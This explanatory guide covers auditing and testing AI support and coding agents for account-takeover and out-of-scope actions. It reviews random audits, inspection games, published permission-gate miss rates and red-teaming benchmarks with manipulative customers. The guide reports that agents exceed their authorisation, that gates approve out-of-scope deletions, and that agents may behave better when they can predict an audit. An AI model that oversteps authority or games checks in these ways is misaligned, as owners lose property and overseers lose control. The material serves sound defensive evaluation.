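Tests may also improve or worsen behaviour. By making dangerous requests less rare, they could keep reviewers alert, but the measured miss rate would then underestimate the rate in periods without tests. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) studied 17 simulated phishing campaigns at a university, with 192,840 observations of 19,341 employees. Employees who clicked on one test clicked on the next 20% of the time, compared with 9% for those who hadn't.

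The researchers attribute most of this repeat clicking to lasting differences between employees. They estimate that clicking and then seeing the training page raised the chance of clicking again by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points, possibly because a mistake without consequences made people bolder. Training pages that used emotional framing or explained how to report a suspicious email largely removed this effect, while marking up the warning signs in the email slightly increased it.

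For a support desk, that favours giving reviewers short feedback on exactly what to do next time. The desk could also give its most sensitive requests to reviewers who do well on the tests, but it shouldn't assume they can't be fooled, since over half of the hospital employees clicked on at least one simulated email during the trial.

### Why a longer queue can catch fewer attacks

Each of these measures takes reviewers' time, as does every extra request the rule escalates. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats attention as a limited resource and simulates how asking for more reviews can eventually reduce protection. The paper doesn't measure this effect in real reviewers, but a simple calculation shows how it could happen.

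Suppose a reviewer has four hours a day, enough for 48 requests at five minutes each or 240 at one minute each. The reviewer catches 80% of attacks when spending five minutes on each request, but only 30% when spending one. If the 48 requests with the highest stakes include eight of the day's ten attacks, reviewing only those 48 catches an average of 6.4 attacks. Reviewing all 240 includes all ten attacks but catches an average of only three.

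The shorter queue is better only if it still includes the attacks, so the desk should choose the 48 requests by what each action can do, not by how the request is worded. When there are too many requests to review in a day, the unreviewed ones should wait. Otherwise, an attacker could flood the queue to get a dangerous request approved by default.

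## Auditing a random sample of what was let through

Reviewers see only the requests that the escalation rule sends them. If the rule lets a disguised request through, the desk may not hear of it until the owner complains. A random audit fully checks requests chosen at random from those the rule let through, so it can include requests that nobody had a reason to suspect.

An attacker can learn from a rule's decisions which requests it flags, but can't predict a random draw. If the desk audits a random one in 20 of the requests its rule let through, a thief's request that passes the rule has a 5% chance of a full check, whatever its wording. The thief can avoid that risk only by using a channel the draw doesn't cover or by tampering with the draw.

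An operator may audit requests to stop takeovers, deter thieves or measure what the rule misses. To stop a takeover, the desk has to finish the audit before the change takes effect. Audits deter thieves only if the thieves know about them and have something to lose. To measure what the rule misses, the desk can audit requests a day later, provided the sample is drawn fairly and the check is reliable.

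### Why inspectors choose by lot

Inspection games are mathematical models of an inspector with limited resources and a person who has a reason to break the rules. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) lists applications in arms control, tax auditing and fare evasion. Neither player does well by being predictable. A person who can predict inspections obeys the rules when one is coming, which wastes the inspection, and breaks them otherwise. In equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, both choose at random.

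Suppose an inspector can visit a warehouse on only one of two nights. A thief who wants to steal once can see whether the inspector came on the first night. The thief gains 1 from a successful theft and loses 1 if caught. An inspector who always comes on the first night leaves the second unguarded. Tossing a coin is better, but a thief who waits still finds the second night unguarded half the time. Under von Stengel's formula, the inspector comes on the first night with probability 1/3. A thief who steals that night then gains (2/3 × 1) − (1/3 × 1) = 1/3 on average, as does a thief who waits.

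A fixed audit quota is risky because a thief who can count audits can tell when it has run out. If a desk stops after 5,000 audits each month, the thief can then attack safely until the next month. The desk can avoid this by giving every request an independent 5% chance of being audited. It would then average 4,975 audits a month, and the number would stay within about 140 of that in 19 months out of 20.

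In von Stengel's model, the inspector's best strategy doesn't depend on how many violations have already succeeded. That suits a support desk, which doesn't know how many takeovers it has missed.

*Optimal Auditing, Insurance, and Redistribution* (Mookherjee and Png, 1989) studies taxes and insurance when an authority must pay for an audit to learn a person's true income. The paper shows that the authority should generally audit some reports at random and reward people whose audited reports prove truthful. Random audits save money because the chance of an audit can be enough to make lying unprofitable. The reward makes honesty more attractive to people who could lie instead. It wouldn't influence a thief, who has no honest version of the request to make, but a desk might still compensate customers for the delay an audit causes.

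Blocki, Christin and colleagues (2013), in *Audit Games*, let the defender choose a level of punishment as well as the audit probabilities. They give the example of a hospital that audits its employees' access to patient records. If the hospital audits access to a record with probability p and sets a punishment x, an employee who wrongly opens that record has an expected payoff of

p × (A − x) + (1 − p) × U,

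where A is the employee's payoff if the hospital audits the access, before any punishment, and U is the payoff if it doesn't. Punishment also has a cost for the hospital, since heavy fines can create a fearful workplace. *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (2014) extends the model to several auditors who can each examine only some targets, such as managers who audit only their own staff.

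The hospital announces its policy first, and the employee responds to it. Blocki and colleagues want the policy to work even if everyone knows it, as a good encryption method does. A desk can publish its audit rate as long as nobody can predict which requests it will audit. Announcing the rate may even help. In one version of von Stengel's game, an inspector who commits to a random schedule does better, because the other player then obeys the rules as long as any inspections remain. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) calls this leadership.

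### When the threat of an audit deters

Suppose a thief gains G from a successful takeover and pays a penalty F if an audit catches the attempt. If the desk audits with probability p and its audits catch every attempt they examine, the thief's expected profit is

(1 − p) × G − p × F.

The attempt loses money on average when

p > G / (G + F).

Suppose a thief can sell a stolen account for $500, much less than the $5,000 the takeover costs the desk. Getting caught costs the thief $50, perhaps for a new phone number and email address. To make attempts unprofitable, the probability of an audit has to exceed 500 / 550, or about 91%. Because the strong check catches only 98% of attempts, the desk would need to audit about 93% of requests, which is nearly all of them. Even if audits caught every attempt, a 5% audit rate would leave the thief an expected profit of $472.50 per attempt.

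*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) uses the same kind of payoff to study false claims for benefits, loans and tax relief. It mentions Virginia's road tolls, where a driver caught evading must pay the toll and a fee of up to $100. With a $5 toll and the full fee, the state needs to catch only about 5% of evaders (5 / 105) to make evasion unprofitable. It can collect the fee because it can trace the car by its number plate.

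A desk can't fine a stranger, but it can sometimes take back a thief's earlier gains. Suppose an audit catches one takeover and leads the desk to ten others by the same thief, which it reverses before the thief sells the accounts. The penalty rises from $50 to $5,050, and the required audit probability falls to about 9%. This works only if the desk can trace the takeovers through something they share, such as a device or a mailbox.

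A higher penalty achieves less if the desk hasn't committed to an audit rate. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) applies inspection games to AI oversight and describes the "paradox of penalties". In equilibrium, a heavier penalty lowers the audit probability, while the rate of good behaviour depends only on the auditor's own payoffs. At the example desk, an audit is worth its cost when more than about 0.08% of requests are takeover attempts. A desk that audits only when it is worth the cost will cut back whenever attempts fall below that rate, and the thieves will return. A heavier penalty lets the desk hold attempts at 0.08% with fewer audits, but doesn't push them lower. Researchers have debated whether the paradox still holds when the game is repeated or has more players.

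### Why tax audits deter better than desk audits

A tax authority knows who filed each return, can collect unpaid tax plus a fine, and deals with the same taxpayer again the next year, whereas a thief caught by a support desk can come back under another name. Beer, Erard and colleagues (2025) explain that a tax audit may also make taxpayers think another is more likely, which can change what they report later.

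Bérgolo, Ceni and colleagues (2017), in *Tax Audits as Scarecrows*, tested how businesses respond to the threat of an audit. Uruguay's tax authority sent letters to 20,440 small and medium-sized firms. Some letters contained only general tax information, while others added the probability of an audit and the size of the penalties. Firms that received the audit figures paid about 7.0% more tax in the following year than firms given only the general information. The effect was half as large in the second year and no longer statistically significant.

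Some of the effect may be unrelated to audits. Another version of the letter, which described public services the country could afford if firms evaded less tax, raised payments by 5.1% in the first year.

The firms also didn't respond to the probabilities as the deterrence condition would predict. The letters gave different figures, such as 8%, 10% or 15%, because the researchers calculated each from a random sample of 50 similar firms. Firms given a higher figure didn't pay more. In a separate group the authority had selected for possible auditing, firms facing a 50% chance of an audit responded no more strongly than those facing a 25% chance. A later survey suggested that the audit figures had lowered firms' estimates of the risk. Bérgolo and colleagues think the letters worked by causing fear, as a scarecrow does, and that firms largely ignored the probabilities.

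A support desk shouldn't count on scaring off thieves this way. The firms had been registered taxpayers for an average of 15 years, and the tax authority knew where to find them. An anonymous thief who makes hundreds of attempts can learn how often they fail, and has no business to lose. The Uruguayan result is more relevant to a desk's own employees, or to business customers with a contract.

### What a 5% audit achieves at the example desk

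The rule based on wording leaves 99,500 requests unflagged each month, including 90 takeover attempts. If the desk uses its $4 strong check to audit a random 5% of these requests before they take effect, the 4,975 audits cost $19,900. On average, they stop 4.41 of the 4.5 attempts in the sample, which saves $22,050. The total monthly cost falls by only $2,150, to about $451,000.

| Policy | Strong checks and audits | Takeovers without a check | Takeovers despite a check | Monthly total |
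|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule based on wording | $2,000 | $450,000 | $1,000 | $453,000 |
| Same rule, 5% audit before requests take effect | $21,900 | $427,500 | $1,450 | $450,850 |
| Same rule, 5% audit afterwards | $21,900 | $450,000 | $1,000 | $472,900 |
| Strong check on every account-control action | $8,000 | $0 | $10,000 | $18,000 |

The audit afterwards stops none of the 100 attempts, assuming the desk can't reverse a takeover. Checking every account-control action stops 98 of them and costs less than half as much as either audit, so a random audit is a poor substitute for that check.

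The audit is much better at revealing that the rule has failed. For each of the 90 attempts, the chance that the desk both draws and recognises it is 0.05 × 0.98, or 4.9%. The chance of finding at least one during the month is therefore

1 − (1 − 0.049)^90 ≈ 99%.

A higher audit rate costs more but exposes the problem sooner:

| Share audited | Monthly cost of audits | Chance of a find within a month | Average takeovers before the first find |
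|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $3,980 | 59% | 101 |
| 5% | $19,900 | 99% | 19 |
| 20% | $79,600 | Over 99.9% | 4 |

A 5% audit misses about 19 takeovers on average before it finds one, however fast the thieves work, provided the desk completes each audit promptly. The first find takes about a week on average with three unflagged attempts a day, and less than two hours with 300. If Meta had audited 1% of completed resets during the six weeks in which attackers exploited the Instagram flaw, its sample could have included four or five takeovers a day.

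One month of audits gives only a rough count of the attempts the rule misses. If the desk finds four, its best estimate is 4 / 0.049, or about 82, with a 95% confidence interval of about 22 to 209. The strong check also finds about ten attempts among the flagged requests, so the rule probably misses between 69% and 95% of all attempts, and even this rough estimate is enough to reject it. If attacks continued at the same rate, a year of audits would narrow the range to about 68 to 118 missed attempts a month.

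Finding nothing in a month of audits wouldn't show that the escalation rule was safe. By the rule of three, as many as 61 attempts could still have escaped escalation, at a cost of about $300,000.

### How far to favour suspicious requests

Auditing every request at the same rate seems wasteful when some actions are much riskier than others. In *Strong profiling is not mathematically optimal for discovering rare malfeasors*, Press asks how strongly screening should favour the most likely suspects. One person in a population is an offender, and each person i has a known probability p_i of being the offender. At each screening, a checkpoint picks person i with probability q_i, and it may pick the same person more than once. The average number of screenings needed to find the offender is the sum of p_i / q_i over everyone. Press shows that this number is lowest when each q_i is proportional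 to the square root of p_i.

Suppose the population has 100 people, and ten of them are each nine times as likely to be the offender as any of the other 90. Then there is a 50% chance that the offender is one of the ten.

| Screening method | Share of screenings spent on the ten | Average screenings needed |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone equally | 10% | 100 |
| In proportion to suspicion | 50% | 100 |
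| In proportion to the square root of suspicion | 25% | 80 |

Screening in direct proportion to suspicion does no better than ignoring suspicion, because the checkpoint keeps stopping the same innocent people. If it could keep a list and screen each person only once, starting with the ten, it would need about 30 screenings on average.

A desk normally audits a request only once, so Press's result doesn't apply directly to individual requests. It applies better when the desk may audit the same account, employee or AI agent many times. Press also doesn't account for offenders who adapt. Thieves will move to any kind of request that the desk never audits, which is a separate reason to keep every audit rate above zero.

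Press also considers screenings that can miss the offender, and finds that people whom a single screening is more likely to miss need more screenings. On a support desk, a channel where auditors can only read transcripts may need more audits than one where they can phone the owner.

Audit rates can be simple. *Incentivizing Truthfulness Through Audits in Strategic Classification* (2020) finds that good audit policies are easier to design when everyone who meets a standard gets the benefit than when people compete for limited places. A support desk is in the easier position because approving one customer's request doesn't stop it from approving another's. The paper also shows that, under certain assumptions, adjusting audit rates to the mix of reports has no advantage over fixing them in advance.

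### Running the audit

A desk can run the audit in five steps:

1. List every request the rule let through, in every channel, using the logs of the software that carried them out.
2. Set an audit rate for each kind of action, with higher rates for sensitive actions and none at zero.
3. Draw the requests with software that the AI system can't read or change.
4. Audit each one with a stronger check than the one under test.
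5. After a find, carry out a response that the desk chose before the audits began.

If the desk audited 20% of the unflagged account-control actions and 1% of everything else, it would do about 1,370 audits a month at a cost of about $5,500. On average, it would find about 18 of the 90 attempts, compared with between four and five if it audited everything at 5%. The 1% rate covers actions the desk has wrongly classed as harmless and paths it has forgotten.

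Because the sampling rates differ, the desk has to weight its finds to estimate the total number of missed attempts. Three finds at the 20% rate represent about 15 missed attempts, while one find at the 1% rate represents about 100. An estimate from a single find is very uncertain, but a takeover among supposedly harmless requests deserves an immediate investigation.

The selection of requests to audit has to stay secret because an AI agent may behave differently when it can predict an audit. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) recommends random sampling to keep agents from learning to behave well only when they are being checked. The agent handling a request shouldn't get any sign of whether the request was selected before it has proposed its action.

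If the audit happens before the change takes effect, whoever requested the change will notice the extra check. A thief can then give up and try again. At a 5% audit rate, the next attempt has a 95% chance of not being audited. The desk can prevent this by requiring the full check for all further changes to that account for a month, including requests through other channels. It should also follow up on abandoned audits, since some will be takeover attempts.

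An audit can't reveal mistakes that its check shares with the rule. Running the wording classifier a second time would miss the same disguised requests. The strong check is enough to test the rule based on wording, but a desk that already runs it on every account-control action needs something stronger, such as calling the owner on a number that has been on file for years. About two takeovers a month get past the strong check, among 1,902 approved actions. A 5% audit would include one of them in only about one month in ten, so the desk would need to audit a much larger share to learn about them quickly. For AI agents, *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms* suggests reconstructing the full history of an interaction, inspecting the tool logs and replaying the episode under different conditions.

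At a 5% audit rate, one find implies about 20 missed attempts, so the desk shouldn't wait for a second before acting. It could decide in advance that any confirmed takeover attempt will lead it to:

- block the change and warn the owner
- audit every similar action from the past month
- run the strong check on every account-control action until someone finds and repairs the fault.

Checking all those actions after a find, even if it proves unnecessary, does far less harm than the takeovers that the rule lets through. A doubtful case might lead only to closer monitoring. The desk should also name who may lower the audit rate and what evidence that person needs, because after several quiet months someone will propose cutting the audits to save money.

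## Testing the rule and reading published miss rates

A random audit finds a rule's failures only after customers have begun to depend on the rule. An operator can find many of these failures earlier by trying disguised requests in a test environment. Vendors and researchers also publish test results, but the results are easy to misread. For Claude Code's auto mode alone, published miss rates range from under 6% to 81%.

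### Why auto mode's miss rates differ so much

When Anthropic introduced auto mode, it reported that the classifier missed, or allowed, 17% of 52 real overeager actions. These came from its employees' sessions, where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The fast filter alone missed 6.6%, but the reasoning stage then overruled some of its blocks.

The true miss rate for such actions may be higher than 17%. The sample includes only actions that somebody noticed, and those may also be easier for a model to catch. Anthropic also used these cases to tune the fast filter and to compare possible inputs for the classifier, so they weren't new to the system. The miss rate was 5.7% on 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside.

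In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) designed a harder test with 128 requests to cancel computing jobs, restart services, or delete stored files and code branches. Many of the requests were vague about the exact targets. For each request, the researchers listed the targets the agent was allowed to change, and they counted a miss whenever a change to an unlisted target went through. Auto mode missed 115 of 142 changes to unlisted targets, or 81.0%.

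Of the 253 changes that agents attempted, 93 (36.8%) never reached the classifier, because auto mode doesn't review edits to files inside the project. In this test, those files included the live records of jobs and stored files, so editing a record could have the same effect as deleting the job or file it described. Agents often edited these records because they couldn't find the usual command. The gap matters more to operators who keep live records in project files than to developers who edit only source code.

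Let b be the share of dangerous actions that bypass a gate, and m the gate's miss rate on the rest. The overall miss rate is

b + (1 − b) × m.

In the test, 51 of the 142 out-of-scope actions bypassed the classifier, and the classifier allowed 64 of the other 91. The overall miss rate was therefore 0.359 + 0.641 × 0.703 = 0.81. Sending every edit to the classifier would have helped only a little unless its own miss rate of 70.3% also fell. The classifier also blocked 31.9% of the permitted actions it reviewed, so it wasn't simply lenient.

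Anthropic later had Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attack auto mode for two weeks. Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions, shared some of the successful ones with Anthropic and kept a separate set secret. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

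On the secret set, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old one missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one caught. If the old version missed 12% of that set too, the new version's miss rate would be 0.5 × 12% + 0.02 × 88%, or about 7.8%. Most of the improvement therefore seems to carry over to attacks Anthropic hadn't seen. Anthropic doesn't report whether false alarms rose.

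| Dangerous cases | Who chose them | What counted as a miss | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 real overeager actions | Anthropic | Classifier allowed the action | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic data leaks | Anthropic | Classifier allowed the action | 5.7% |
| 1,053 commands from the study of paid testers | Anthropic | Auto mode allowed the command | 11% |
| 142 out-of-scope actions | Ji and colleagues | The change went through, reviewed or not | 81% |
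| The 91 of those that the classifier reviewed | Ji and colleagues | Classifier allowed the action | 70% |
| Synthetic attacks in coding sessions | Apollo Research | Classifier allowed the attack | 12%, then 7% |

The 17% miss rate is the closest guide for an agent that oversteps during ordinary coding, and the 81% rate is the closest for one that acts on vague instructions near other people's property. An operator should use the row that best matches its own risks rather than average the rates.

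### OpenAI's figures for Auto-review

Trębacz and colleagues report that Auto-review denied 90.3% of synthetic overeager cases and 99.3% of synthetic prompt-injection cases, which gives miss rates of 9.7% and 0.7%. OpenAI used synthetic cases because its internal traffic contains too few dangerous actions.

The 99.3% covers three kinds of attack: running an attacker's code, stealing secrets and uploading data. When OpenAI adds destructive deletions and data tampering, the figure drops to 90.2%. Trębacz and colleagues say the reviewer allowed most of the missed cases because they weren't serious enough to block, and that researchers often agreed. Some of these misses may be disagreements over labels, but an operator worried about deletions should still use the lower figure.

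Auto-review also scored 96.1% on a benchmark that counts a success if the reviewer would reject at least one action in a session, which is easier than rejecting every harmful action. If an attack takes ten steps and a reviewer independently catches each one only 28% of the time, it will still reject at least one step in 96% of sessions, possibly after the damage is done.

None of these rates describes an attacker who keeps trying, and attackers in OpenAI's own red-teaming sometimes misled the reviewer.

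### Limits that the user never stated

A gate can enforce only the limits it has been given. Ji and colleagues say their lists of permitted targets apply each request's wording mechanically, but later work casts doubt on this. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, ran the same 128 requests on newer versions of Claude Code and Codex and on a third coding agent, Qwen Code. The gates approved 54% of out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 93% in Codex and 80% in Qwen Code.

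Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in any tool output. In one case, the user asked to delete old files but didn't mention that colleagues' files were off limits. The 81% in the earlier test probably also includes many unstated rules, although Yang and colleagues examined only their own runs.

That only partly excuses the gates, because Anthropic instructs its classifier to treat whatever the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user approves it. By that standard, a vague request should lead to a block or a question.

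To separate missing information from bad judgment, the researchers replayed the recorded actions to each gate without running them. They then added one statement to each request and repeated the replay. The statement named the permitted environment, owner and software component.

| Agent | Misses, original request | Misses, limits stated | False alarms, original request | False alarms, limits stated |
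|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20% to 26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Misses and false alarms both fell, which changing a gate's threshold can't normally achieve. In a separate comparison across nine models, the miss rate went from 58% to 62% when the gate was also shown tool outputs but the limits were unstated. Once the limits were stated, the same outputs cut misses from 9% to 2%, partly because a command to cancel a job may give only the job's number.

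Stronger models didn't reliably help. With Claude Opus 5.5 as the reviewer, misses in Claude Code fell from ten of 24 to one, but only because the model refused to answer at the second stage and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. False alarms on 224 authorised actions rose from 23 to 134. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that many blocked operations were failed reviews rather than correct denials. A tester should record failed reviews separately, because fixing the failure may turn those blocks into approvals.

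Codex's remaining errors had a different cause. In one run with the limits stated, its reviewer rated the authorisation for 76 of 84 out-of-scope actions as low, yet approved 16 of them. In 15 of the 16, it mentioned that the effects were small, contained or reversible. The reviewer let a risk score override a prohibition, which Surapani and colleagues warn against.

Yang and colleagues also reran all 128 tasks on each agent with the limits stated. None of the 384 runs produced an out-of-scope action, and the share of tasks that Claude Code finished correctly rose from 25% to 94%. These results are a best case, since the researchers took the limits from the answer key, and real users may leave some out or get them wrong. All the out-of-scope actions in the study came from honest requests, and it didn't test attackers who adapt to a gate's refusals. At a support desk, the limits have to come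 from the operator's policy and records, because a thief would state limits loose enough to allow the theft.

### What a small sample can show

Seventeen percent of 52 is nine misses. A 95% confidence interval gives a range for the true rate, calculated so that about 95% of such intervals from repeated samples would contain it. For an observed miss rate p in n independent tests, one standard version, the Wilson interval, is

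(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where z is 1.96. With p = 9/52 and n = 52, it runs from about 9% to 30%. A rival gate that missed five of 52 similar actions would have an interval of about 4% to 21%, so the two results wouldn't establish which gate was better.

If the true miss rate is m, the chance of no misses in n independent tests is (1 − m)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the rule of three for perfect scores, an upper limit on m of roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Thirty tests without a miss allow a miss rate of up to 10%, and 300 allow up to 1%. With one miss, the limit rises to about 4.7/n, so the operator would need about 470 tests to reach 1%. At the example desk, 1% of a month's 100 takeover attempts is one takeover, or $5,000.

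Both formulas assume independent tests. One vague request can produce several related actions, so Ji and colleagues calculated their interval of 73.8% to 87.4% by resampling whole requests. Tests that share a disguise aren't independent either, so a tester who tries one disguise on 300 accounts learns little about other disguises.

The same gate can also give different results when it reviews an action again. In Yang and colleagues' original runs, Claude Code's gate missed 13 of the 24 out-of-scope actions. In two replays, it missed 10 and 16 of them. A difference of a few percentage points in miss rate between versions may therefore come from this variation alone.

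The fall from 12% to 7% after Apollo's attacks is hard to assess without knowing the number of attacks. If the secret set had 100 attacks and an initial miss rate of 12%, about six attacks were newly caught and two newly missed, which could easily be due to chance. With 1,000 attacks, the counts would be about 60 and 18, and chance would be an unlikely explanation.

An interval accounts only for chance variation in which cases were sampled. It doesn't correct for sampled cases that differ from those the operator will face, which is why the interval around 17% is far from 81%.

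### Customer-service agents and manipulative users

The coding tests mostly assume an honest user. *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* (Nakash, Kour and colleagues, 2025) used simulated customers who wanted things that company policy forbade. The researchers adapted 20 airline cases and 30 retail cases from an existing benchmark and ran each four times. An attack succeeded only if the agent carried out the forbidden action, not if it merely got confused.

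Against an airline agent running on GPT-4o, a customer who used no strategy succeeded in 42.5% of runs. A system that planned around the policy succeeded in 70.0%, or 55.0% without the component that analysed the policy. Newer models may do much better, but the gap suggests that tests with cooperative customers can make an agent look safer than it is. Testers should also assume that attackers know the policy.

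The retail agents had to authenticate customers before sensitive actions. The planned attacks got past this rule in 2.5% of runs with GPT-4o and 31.7% with the weakest model, which is another reason to enforce such rules in software.

*FraudBench* (Pai and Xian, 2026) tested four newer agents that could change contact details, reset PINs and move money at a simulated bank. They handled between 49.5% and 64.5% of 107 attack tasks safely. The best agent dropped to 51.0% when it had to find the relevant policy itself among 698 documents, so a test that gives the agent the right policy will overstate its performance.

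The other 35% to 50% of tasks include more than successful frauds, because an agent could also fail by escalating for the wrong reason or not recognising a warning sign. On the other hand, a language model graded the runs without a separate check of the tool calls, so it may have overlooked some unsafe actions. The results for single types of fraud are also very uncertain. Each agent stopped between three and eight of nine account takeovers, and the intervals for the lowest and highest results, 12% to 65% and 57% to 98%, overlap. The released tasks included no honest customers, so nobody can tell how many each agent would have turned away.

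*TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested a retail agent and included harmless tasks. The simulated customer couldn't see the policy but adapted its approach to the agent's answers. Across six models, the average failure rate was 17.5% higher than with four earlier attack methods. It rose by a further 17.0% when the customer first completed an unrelated, harmless task in the same conversation. Two defences cut failures by only 8% to 9% on average.

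A failure in this test could mean that the agent took a forbidden action or that it didn't complete a legitimate alternative the customer finally accepted. The benchmark's 2,024 attack tasks come from 17 basic scenarios, so it is much better evidence about variations on those scenarios than about new kinds of fraud.

### Choosing the test cases

A tester should start from the harmful result and look for every way to reach it, including ways the classifier never reviews. At the example desk, the result might be a changed email address on a test account. The tester tries chat, phone, the old version of the app and any tool that can write to the account records, then checks the records directly. Testing only the requests that reach the classifier would measure m but not b.

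Each dangerous case also needs a harmless partner, like the safe twins that Wu and colleagues used to test Caper. *SudoBench* (2026) sorts the results of each pair into four outcomes:

| | Unauthorised action refused | Unauthorised action carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised action carried out | Correct | Too lenient |
| Authorised action refused or failed | Too strict, or unable to do the task | Reversed |

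In one group of tests, agents carried out neither action in up to 48.4% of pairs. A test with only attacks would have counted all of those pairs as successes. Tuning a gate until it raises no false alarms is the opposite mistake, and in *Influence Is Not Authority* (2026) it left 75.0% of the matched unauthorised actions undetected with one model and 62.5% with another. The operator should therefore report misses and false alarms at the same setting.

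Someone other than the developers should write some of the cases and keep them secret until the final test. Once the developers have studied the failures, those cases can help improve the rule but no longer give a fair estimate of its miss rate. When CAISI raised attack success from 11% to 81%, it developed the attacks on some tasks and measured them on others. The attacks also worked in three environments CAISI hadn't designed them for, so keeping a system's details private may offer limited protection.

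Testers also need to see refusals and try again. In the airline test by Nakash and colleagues, success against GPT-4o rose from 70.0% in one try to 85.0% within four. If every try had an independent 70% chance, four tries would have succeeded 99% of the time, so some cases must have been much harder than others. The operator should record success by number of tries, because calculating it from the single-try rate can give the wrong answer.

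Some attempts should span a whole conversation. Pai and Xian include requests that would be acceptable from a customer with a clean history but become unsafe after a failed identity check. A tester who resets the conversation before every request can't find out whether the desk remembers an earlier failure. The test should also continue across channels, since a thief may fail in chat and then try again by phone.

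### Scoring by harm

A miss rate gives the same weight to a small refund and a stolen account. Suppose a test contains 90 false refund claims of $95 each and ten account takeover attempts that would cost $5,000 each. A rule that misses nine refund claims has a miss rate of 9% and a loss of $855, while a rule that misses two takeovers has a miss rate of 2% and a loss of $10,000.

To estimate the loss in real use, the operator should calculate a miss rate for each kind of attack, multiply it by the expected number of attempts and the loss from each miss, and add the results, so that the mix of cases in the test doesn't distort the total. A severity scale can help when harm has no obvious price. Anthropic graded coding sessions from 0, for a fully reversible local change, to 10, for irreversible harm to a whole company, with 7 for damage such as deleting rows from a live database.

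Tests should count unauthorised actions as well as harm. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 286 tasks based on 44 real cases in which an agent had exceeded its instructions. Agents exceeded their instructions in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. In matched tasks, the rates were similar whether the unauthorised action caused direct harm (17.9%) or not (20.8%). An agent that archives emails without permission may do no damage, but the same behaviour could be expensive when the agent has access to payments.

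Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for those that didn't. The agents decided for themselves when to ask, so asking may not explain the whole difference. An operator could test this by requiring a question in a random half of the runs, and should count the questions as a burden on users.

The operator should set the pass mark before the test. For the example desk, that might be no misses in 300 varied takeover attempts and at most nine refusals in 300 matched honest requests. The operator should rerun the test whenever someone changes the model, a tool or the approval policy, and should replace any secret cases the developers have seen with new ones.
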